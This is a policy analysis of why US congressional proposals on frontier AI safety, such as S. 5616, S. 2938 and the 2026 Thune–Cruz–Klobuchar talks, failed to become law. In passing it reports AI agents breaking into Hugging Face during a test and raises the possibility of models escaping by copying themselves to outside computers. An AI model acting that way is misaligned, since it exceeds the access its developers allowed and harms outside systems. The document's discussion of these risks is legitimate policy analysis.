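The Hugging Face case shows why waiting until release to check for loss-of-control risk can be too late. A pathogen recipe usually becomes dangerous when outsiders can get it, so a check before release is timely, but an agent can cause harm as soon as its developer gives it tools and an internet connection. Inside the company, it may also have access that no customer would get, such as the code for the next model or the computers that train it.

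Neither S. 5616 nor S. 2938 counts internal use as deployment. Both bills define deployment as an action by the developer, so a developer would not break either bill's ban on deployment if its model escaped, for example by copying itself to a stranger's computer.

The definition of deployment could also discourage outside safety testing. A developer that sends an unreleased model to a testing firm has arguably provided access outside its custody, and so deployed it. Under S. 5616, the developer might have to finish the government's evaluation before getting independent help with its own. An exception for safety testing would solve this.

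Under S. 5616, the office might find that a model can break into almost any network and forbid its release, but the company could go on using it to write software on its own network. Some duties would still apply inside the company:

- Under the framework, it would have to remain registered or licensed and keep up its risk management, data governance and incident reporting.
- Under S. 5616, it would have to follow the standards for red-teaming and for protecting weights, and report on how it did so. These duties depend on the unclear condition about access for American users.
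- Under S. 2938, it would have to participate in testing and hand over material on request, starting when it takes steps toward a training run. The model must be "for use in interstate or foreign commerce".

The codification bills would impose no duties at all.

The commerce condition in S. 2938 probably covers a model that writes code for products the company sells across the country. Coverage is less certain for a model that only runs experiments, because the company could argue that it built the model for research and would build a different one for customers. Congress could remove the doubt by adding internal use to the definition of a covered developer, though the Energy Department would still have no power to stop that use.

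Giving an agency this power would require a new trigger for review. Companies produce many experimental versions of a model, and reviewing each one would overwhelm the agency and slow harmless research. Congress could instead require a review before a developer lets a model above the compute threshold work without close supervision on the internet or on the company's own AI research. The agency would then have to inspect work inside the laboratory, where companies keep their most valuable secrets and where compliance would be hardest to verify.

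## Why none of the proposals became law

Neither the full House nor the full Senate voted on any of the four proposals. Opponents therefore rarely had to explain themselves, and some of the reasons given here for the failure are inferences from dates and from what congressional leaders said about AI in general.

Most bills fail, whatever their subject. Congress has worked on online privacy and children's safety for much longer than on frontier models, and bills on both subjects were stuck in 2026. According to IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, a House package on children's safety lacked support in the Senate, largely because it left out a duty of care (a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions). A House Republican privacy bill was waiting in committee with no timetable. An obstacle that explains why a particular AI proposal failed should therefore be weaker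 in the cases where Congress did act.

### No text, or no time

The 2023 framework was a page of principles, which a committee cannot amend or approve, and no bill appears to have followed it.

S. 5616 was a complete bill, but Romney introduced it on December 19, 2024, and that Congress ended on January 3. Fifteen days over Christmas would not have been enough for a markup, a Senate debate and a House vote, even if most members had supported the bill. Romney was also retiring, but that probably mattered less than the date, because any of the four cosponsors could have reintroduced the bill in 2025.

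Late introduction does not explain why the other two bills did not become law. Cantwell introduced the Senate bill to codify the AI Safety Institute with more than eight months left in the congressional term, and Hawley and Blumenthal introduced S. 2938 with 15 months left.

Romney's group took 15 months to go from its hearing to a bill. The subject's difficulty caused some of the delay, but Thune and Klobuchar had written a detailed bill by November 2023, so a faster schedule was possible.

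The framework and S. 5616 never had a real chance of passing, so their failure is poor evidence that Congress would have rejected licensing or a veto over releases. It mostly shows that the sponsors did not get a text ready in time.

### The committee that controlled the bills

Both S. 5616 and S. 2938 went to the Senate Commerce Committee, where neither Hawley nor Blumenthal had a seat. Their public platform was a Judiciary subcommittee, which let them question chief executives but not advance S. 2938. Putting the program in the Energy Department did not solve this problem, because the Senate refers a bill according to its main subject.

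Cruz became the committee's chairman after Republicans won the Senate in 2024. On September 10, 2025, 19 days before Hawley and Blumenthal introduced S. 2938, he released what he called a "light-touch" framework for AI. Roll Call (2025) reported that it came with a draft bill that would let companies apply for two-year exemptions from some federal rules. S. 2938 would instead have placed a new duty on AI developers.

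A chairman who dislikes a bill can block it by leaving it off the agenda. Cruz does not appear to have explained publicly why the committee never took up S. 2938. The framework is good evidence of a motive, but it may also have mattered that only one committee member had cosponsored the bill.

In 2024 the committee, chaired by Cantwell, approved both the codification bill and the Thune–Klobuchar bill, but neither reached a vote in the full Senate. Committee control therefore explains where S. 2938 stopped, but not why those two bills failed.

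Committee jurisdiction may also help explain Hawley's interest in liability. A bill that amends the main federal anti-hacking law would normally go to the Judiciary Committee, where he does have a seat.

### The closed forums and the two reports of 2024

Schumer, the majority leader in 2023, took up AI himself rather than leaving it to the committees. He organized nine closed-door "AI Insight Forums", where senators met technology executives and other guests. In 2024, a bipartisan working group he had formed published a report, usually called the roadmap. It recommended that the country spend at least $32 billion over three years to develop AI and put safeguards around it, according to an Associated Press article carried by WFTV. By comparison, S. 5616 would have authorized $50 million for its review office.

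Hickok and Rotenberg, who had asked Schumer in June 2023 to open the meetings to the public, argue that the secrecy contributed to the failure of AI legislation. They write that without public hearings, the press and the public understood little about the proposals or the need to act. They also complain that the report contained little about guardrails.

Their argument about public understanding does not fit the cases well. The Judiciary subcommittee's 2023 hearings were public and produced the licensing framework, which did not become law. By June 2026, 52 percent of Americans told the Pew Research Center that they were more concerned than excited about AI, up from 37 percent in 2021, and Congress still had not passed a law on frontier models.

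The forums may have done more harm by using up time. In 2023 and 2024, the president wanted Congress to legislate on AI, and Schumer, the Senate majority leader, was interested in the subject. That combination ended in January 2025. Senators with their own ideas had a reason to wait for Schumer's process. Romney's group, for example, sent its options to the four senators leading that process before it wrote a bill. But this is an inference, and nobody can know whether the committees would have used the time better.

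Schumer's explanation, according to Hickok and Rotenberg, was that Senate Republicans walked away from negotiations. That may be true, though he had an interest in saying so. He also controlled the Senate's schedule and did not bring Cantwell's bill to a vote, even though he had cosponsored it. A contested bill can take up most of a week, and in late 2024 the Senate had other business to finish.

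The House had a more conventional process, but party leaders also felt no pressure to act on the resulting report. Its bipartisan task force had 24 members, with Obernolte as chair and Lieu as co-chair, and published the report in 2024. The two later put more than 20 earlier proposals into the American Leadership in AI Act, but did not introduce it until April 2026. The bill had not had a markup by late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). According to WYSO's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026), leaders of both parties greeted the task force's report and Obernolte's later work with "a shrug".

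### Companies as opponents and supporters

Many people say technology companies blocked the bills. Daniel Cochrane of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, told NPR that Congress had "fiddled under the influence of big tech lobbyists" while the states acted.

The codification bills failed even though leading developers had endorsed the House version, so opposition from these companies can't have been the cause. Their support may not have been very strong, however, since OpenAI and Anthropic already had testing agreements with the institute and would keep them without a statute. Endorsing a bill takes little effort, but a serious lobbying campaign requires money and favors that a company may prefer to use on a tax or chip bill.

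In 2026 the companies lobbied hard on a different issue, the growing number of state AI laws. Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal* reported that they were pressing Congress to deal with these laws a day after President Trump signed the June order on voluntary reviews. By then OpenAI had accepted mandatory review of models and was urging Congress to build on existing state laws. Altman visited the leaders of both parties to promote the plan.

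One report describes a developer holding up a particular bill. Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were close to proposing legislation in the fall of 2026 when disagreements with Anthropic put the deal on hold, according to Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to proposing a bill*. Anthropic reportedly wanted the bill to require public disclosure of the risks from its systems. It also reportedly objected to giving the Commerce Department an "ongoing injunction power", which presumably meant a continuing ability to have a company's activities stopped.

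This evidence is weak because Newsquawk was relaying a Punchbowl report that relied on unnamed sources. The objection also seems to be about the form of the power, since Anthropic's own draft law of October 2026 would let the government block a model with a judge's approval. If the report is right, though, a developer that publicly supported regulation delayed it by disagreeing about the details.

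Support from AI companies can also lose a bill votes. Semafor noted that Republicans hostile to the technology industry, such as Hawley, were reluctant to give these companies anything that looked like a win. If OpenAI praised a bill, some of the senators most worried about the company might therefore not vote for it.

### The change of president

President Biden's administration asked Congress for AI legislation after the 2023 executive order, and Biden would probably have signed a bill to codify the institute his administration had created. The 2024 bills failed without any threat of a veto.

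In January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. When Hawley and Blumenthal introduced S. 2938 that September, the bill conflicted with the new president's stated priorities, and a Republican chairman had little reason to advance it. Trump does not appear to have publicly threatened to veto the bill, so the effect of his priorities on it is an inference.

The evidence is much better for 2026. On September 14 Trump said that existing authorities were adequate for regulating and prosecuting technology companies, which Reuters took as a sign that he would not sign new rules. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports that on social media he dismissed the warnings about AI as a "hoax" and a "sick conspiracy", and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

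A bill that the president will not sign needs the votes of two-thirds of both chambers, rather than 60 votes in the Senate. Few congressional leaders want to schedule a vote that makes their own members choose between the president and a popular safety bill that will fail anyway. Thune kept negotiating despite Trump's opposition, but that opposition made success less likely and gave other Republicans a reason to wait.

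The administration's voluntary program also weakened the case for a statute. Hawley told Roll Call that the government was already doing some of the testing proposed in S. 2938 informally, which he welcomed, but that he wanted "a little more process around it". A senator less interested in the subject could conclude that informal testing was enough. The June order may also have made Democrats less willing to negotiate. Cantwell told Semafor that "we were willing to talk" before the order.

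### The fight over state laws

In 2025 the most important AI debate in Congress was about whether to stop states from regulating AI. The House put a ban on state AI regulation into that year's budget bill, which needed a simple majority in the Senate instead of 60 votes. Provisions in such a bill must directly affect the budget, which a plain ban would not do. Cruz therefore revised the provision to make certain federal money conditional on states agreeing not to regulate AI (The Texas Tribune, 2025).

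Thune supported the freeze, saying in Axios' *Thune urges "light touch" on AI regulations* (2025) that the way to lead in AI was not "a heavy hand of government". But 17 Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, asked the Senate to drop the freeze and let the states protect their people. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that Commerce Secretary Lutnick supported a revised version, which Cruz had negotiated with Blackburn.

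The revised version would have frozen state AI laws for five years. Cantwell objected that it gave AI and social media companies a new shield against lawsuits and state rules, calling it "Section 230 on steroids". In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing to Protect Kids and Consumers*, she also warned that Lutnick could make states accept the freeze or lose broadband money.

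Blackburn then abandoned the compromise, arguing that Congress could not block state laws until it had passed federal ones on children's online safety and privacy (Axios, 2025). The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the freeze (Andrews, *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*). House Republicans considered adding it to the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, an idea Thune had already called controversial, but gave up in December 2025. Hawley, Blackburn and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin, who had jointly opposed the original freeze, welcomed the retreat (Fox News, *State-level AI rules survive — for now — as Senate sinks moratorium*).

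This fight can't have affected the proposals of 2023 and 2024, but it may have hurt S. 2938 in two ways, even though that bill contains no preemption clause. A member who mainly wanted one national standard would get nothing from a bill that left every state law in place. And the bill's two Republican supporters, Hawley and Blackburn, had just helped defeat a priority of Cruz, the chairman whose committee they needed. That can't have helped the bill, though there is no evidence that Cruz held it against them.

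Preemption became a much larger obstacle in 2026. Kat Cammack, a Florida Republican, called it one of the most difficult issues Congress would face. House Republican leaders supported broad limits on state laws, while many Democrats and some Republicans opposed them. The main dispute is whether a federal rule should be a floor or a ceiling. Suppose federal law gave developers seven days to report an incident and a state gave them three. A federal ceiling would prevent the state from enforcing its shorter deadline, while a federal floor would let the state require reports within three days.

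A federal ceiling gives companies a single rule across the country, and some of them may accept a stricter federal law to get it. But it also prevents states from making up for a weak federal law. Cantwell opposes preemption if the federal standard is too weak, and Lieu has said he would reject a bill that treats federal rules as a ceiling. The FRONTIER Act, as Trahan and Obernolte introduced it, would stop states from placing new obligations on developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting, but on November 19, 2026, Trahan published an outline that would keep the stricter state laws. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by December 1, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). A version that satisfies Democrats may therefore lose the bill's main Republican sponsor.

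### What Congress did pass

In May 2025 Trump signed a law that makes it a federal crime to share non-consensual nude images, real or made with AI, and requires online platforms to remove them. The Texas Tribune credited Cruz with getting the bill through Congress.

The chairman of the Commerce Committee wanted this law and the president was willing to sign it, so it avoided the obstacles that S. 2938 faced. Its subject was also easier to legislate on, because anyone can understand the harm from a single picture and a victim can testify about it. Congress did not have to settle on a compute threshold, decide which tests predict a disaster or choose an agency to run them. The law places duties on the platforms that carry the images, not on the companies that train AI models.

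The annual defense authorization act did not get around these difficulties. Supporters of the AI Safety Institute failed to get it into the fiscal 2025 act, and supporters of the ban on state laws failed to get the ban into the fiscal 2026 act.

The Senate also kept moving easier bills while AI safety legislation stalled. In the fall of 2026 it passed two bills from Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, on health care cybersecurity and customer service at the tax agency. A Republican objection blocked his AI safety bill (Belmore, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, 2026). On November 9 the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on federal permits that includes protections for electricity customers against the costs of data centers (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). An AI-related bill could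 get more than 60 votes when it dealt with electricity costs, which constituents already worried about.

### Whether an incident was all that was missing

According to one theory, Congress would act once an AI system did something alarming in public. Solender noted that bipartisan cooperation now tends to revive in a crisis. After the start of the pandemic and the January 2021 attack on the Capitol, Congress passed a $1.2 trillion infrastructure law, a $280 billion law on semiconductors and research, and the first major gun safety law in decades, with votes from both parties.

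The events of 2026 tested this theory fairly well. In July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned. He said he left partly because AI developers "earnestly believe" that their own technology could kill everyone before the decade is over. Leaders of some of the largest AI companies called for slower development, and AI-related stocks fell around the world.

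Congress paid attention to AI risk. Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, and Hawley and Blumenthal asked for a vote on S. 2938. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 10 that senators from both parties might introduce a bill as early as the following week.

But the incident did not settle what the law should contain. Even the Kill Switch Act might not have covered the break-in, which began during a test of an unreleased model. Broadband Breakfast pointed out that the bill applies to systems that companies offer to others, and to incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". A supporter of S. 2938 saw the break-in as an argument for government testing, and a few weeks later Hawley saw it as an argument for making developers pay.

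A clear warning was not enough to produce a law in 2026. A supporter of the theory could reply that the incident was too small, since nobody died and most voters did not lose access to anything they use. A catastrophe might well produce a law within weeks, but the purpose of these proposals is to prevent the catastrophe, and a bill written in an emergency might use whichever definitions were available.

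### The Senate talks of 2026

Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar had a better chance of passing a frontier AI law than any earlier sponsors. Thune was the majority leader, Cruz chaired the relevant committee, and Klobuchar could bring Democratic votes. They also built on the bill Thune and Klobuchar had advanced in 2024, according to Senate aides who spoke to Roll Call.

The new bill was stronger. It would give developers a duty of care to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks, according to CNA's *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. Like the 2024 Thune–Klobuchar bill, it would start with the company's own precautions instead of a government license. But a duty of care is vaguer than a written standard. A developer might isolate its agents from the internet during most tests and still not know whether a regulator would consider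 that reasonable. Reuters could not determine what the negotiators meant by "reasonable."

Gold's *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (2026) followed a day after the hopeful report. The differences concerned how far the bill should go, and there were several of them:

- **Who tests the models.** Stan called this the main fight. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models, while many Republicans wanted the industry to lead. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, proposed that companies work out how to regulate themselves first, after which Congress could write some of their rules into law.
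- **Which risks count.** Cruz described the bill as addressing catastrophic risks "involving biological or nuclear threats". Klobuchar referred more broadly to the greatest risks from AI models. On Cruz's description, a model that escaped its developer's control might not be covered.
- **The power to block a release.** The negotiators were aiming to give the government this power, but had not settled how much it should have or exactly what the courts would do.
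- **State laws.** The draft would stop states from enforcing their own laws on some of the same risks. Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, was outside the talks and had warned against a weak federal standard.

Congress also had little time to act. When the talks became public, the House planned to meet for only one week before the November 3 election, and the Senate for about three. Cruz had canceled a markup before the August recess to concentrate on children's safety. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, did not expect an AI bill to be ready for a vote. Although AI regulation was dominating the news, Senate Republicans did not discuss it in depth at their policy lunch on September 15.

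The House was not eager for the Senate's bill either. Speaker Johnson considered the industry's warnings overstated and said of the companies, "They can self-police, they can self-regulate." He argued that the country would lose its lead over China if it imposed a moratorium on AI development. None of the negotiators was proposing a moratorium, but Johnson's comments gave them little reason to expect a quick vote on a milder bill.

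On September 16, Senator Kennedy planned to ask for unanimous consent to pass a bill requiring a kill switch that companies, not the government, would control. He thought nothing more ambitious was feasible. He told Everett and Gold (2026, *Congress' AI safety window is closing*) that an AI bill would certainly be impossible before the election and probably also in the session after it.

By September 29 the Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar talks had stalled, and Cruz and Klobuchar agreed that the committee would not act before the election. "We don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill," Cruz told Everett and Gold (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). He said any markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session, between the election and the new Congress.

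Many Democrats also had a tactical reason to wait. Semafor reported in June that a broad group of them would rather pass legislation after an election that might give them more control over it, and WYSO described the same attitude in September. Waiting was sensible if they expected to win and believed nothing terrible would happen in the meantime. There is no evidence that Klobuchar was stalling for this reason, and Cantwell was still asking for strong federal standards on the Senate floor on September 15.

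### The election and the lame-duck session

Democrats won both chambers. By Lau and colleagues' count on December 1, the party would have at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44. In one exit poll, 56 percent of voters rated AI and data centers as a major or crucial influence on their vote for Congress. Because the question combined the two, the poll does not show how many voters were thinking of frontier models and how many of data center construction near their homes.

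The result removes some of the obstacles. Cantwell is in line to become chair of the Commerce Committee, and Jeffries is set to replace Johnson as speaker. But even if every Democrat agrees, 56 senators are four short of the 60 needed to end debate. Trump, who remains president until January 2029, could also veto a bill, and supporters would need 11 Republican senators and around 30 Republican House members to override him.

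Democrats also disagree with each other. National Law Review described proposals ranging from standards written by NIST to a federal charter for AI companies, similar to a bank's. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to pause advanced AI development until Congress has created an agency to protect the public. Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado asked the candidates for Democratic leader to set up a special AI committee. Chris Van Hollen supported the idea but lost the leadership race to Schumer, who had not taken a position on it. Some incoming House committee leaders were reportedly lobbying against a similar House panel to protect their own jurisdictions. A special committee could keep one unwilling chair from blocking a bill, though it might just produce another report, as the forums did.

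By early December, Congress had not passed a frontier AI law in its lame-duck session, and the talks between Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar do not appear to have produced a bill. Lieu was still asking for a vote on the Kill Switch Act before the Congress ends on January 3. Cruz was already hoping that the parties could find "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk" in the next Congress.

The AI measure with the best prospects dealt with chip exports. In November, a scandal over Nvidia's chief executive and a former employee of a customer accused of helping China obtain restricted chips led to a bipartisan push for tighter controls. Members already had several bills on the subject and could add their text to the defense authorization act for fiscal 2027. Johnson and Jeffries supported including chip restrictions.

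This suggests a more limited version of the theory about incidents, in which a shocking event can help when members already have a text, a bill to attach it to and leaders who agree on the goal. Concern about China also strengthens the case for chip controls, while opponents use it to argue against rules for American developers. Neither the chip provisions nor the defense act had become law at the start of December, so the comparison could still prove wrong.

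### How strong the evidence is

The table ranks the explanations by the quality of the evidence, not by how much each one mattered.

| Explanation | Where it applies | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| No bill text, or too little time | Framework of 2023; S. 5616 | Strong: the dates and texts are public |
| Disagreement over testing, federal power and state laws | The 2026 Senate talks | Strong: Cruz and Klobuchar confirmed the standstill, and several outlets reported the disputes |
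| Opposition from Trump and Johnson | The 2026 talks; perhaps S. 2938 | Strong on their views, weaker on how much they changed other members' behavior |
| The Commerce chairman's control of the agenda | S. 2938 | Strong that the committee took no action, weaker on the reason |
| Democrats waiting for the election | The 2026 talks | Moderate: news reports about the party in general |
| Company resistance | The 2026 talks | Weak: one relayed report from unnamed sources |
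| Schumer's closed forums | The proposals of 2023 and 2024 | Weak: an argument by critics of the forums |

The failure of the codification bills is the hardest to explain. They had committee approval, company support and a friendly president, and they would have imposed no duties on developers. The short time left after the election and Cruz's amendment on race and sex are both plausible reasons. But the bills lost their last chance when negotiators privately agreed to leave the institute out of the defense act, and the negotiators do not appear to have said publicly why.
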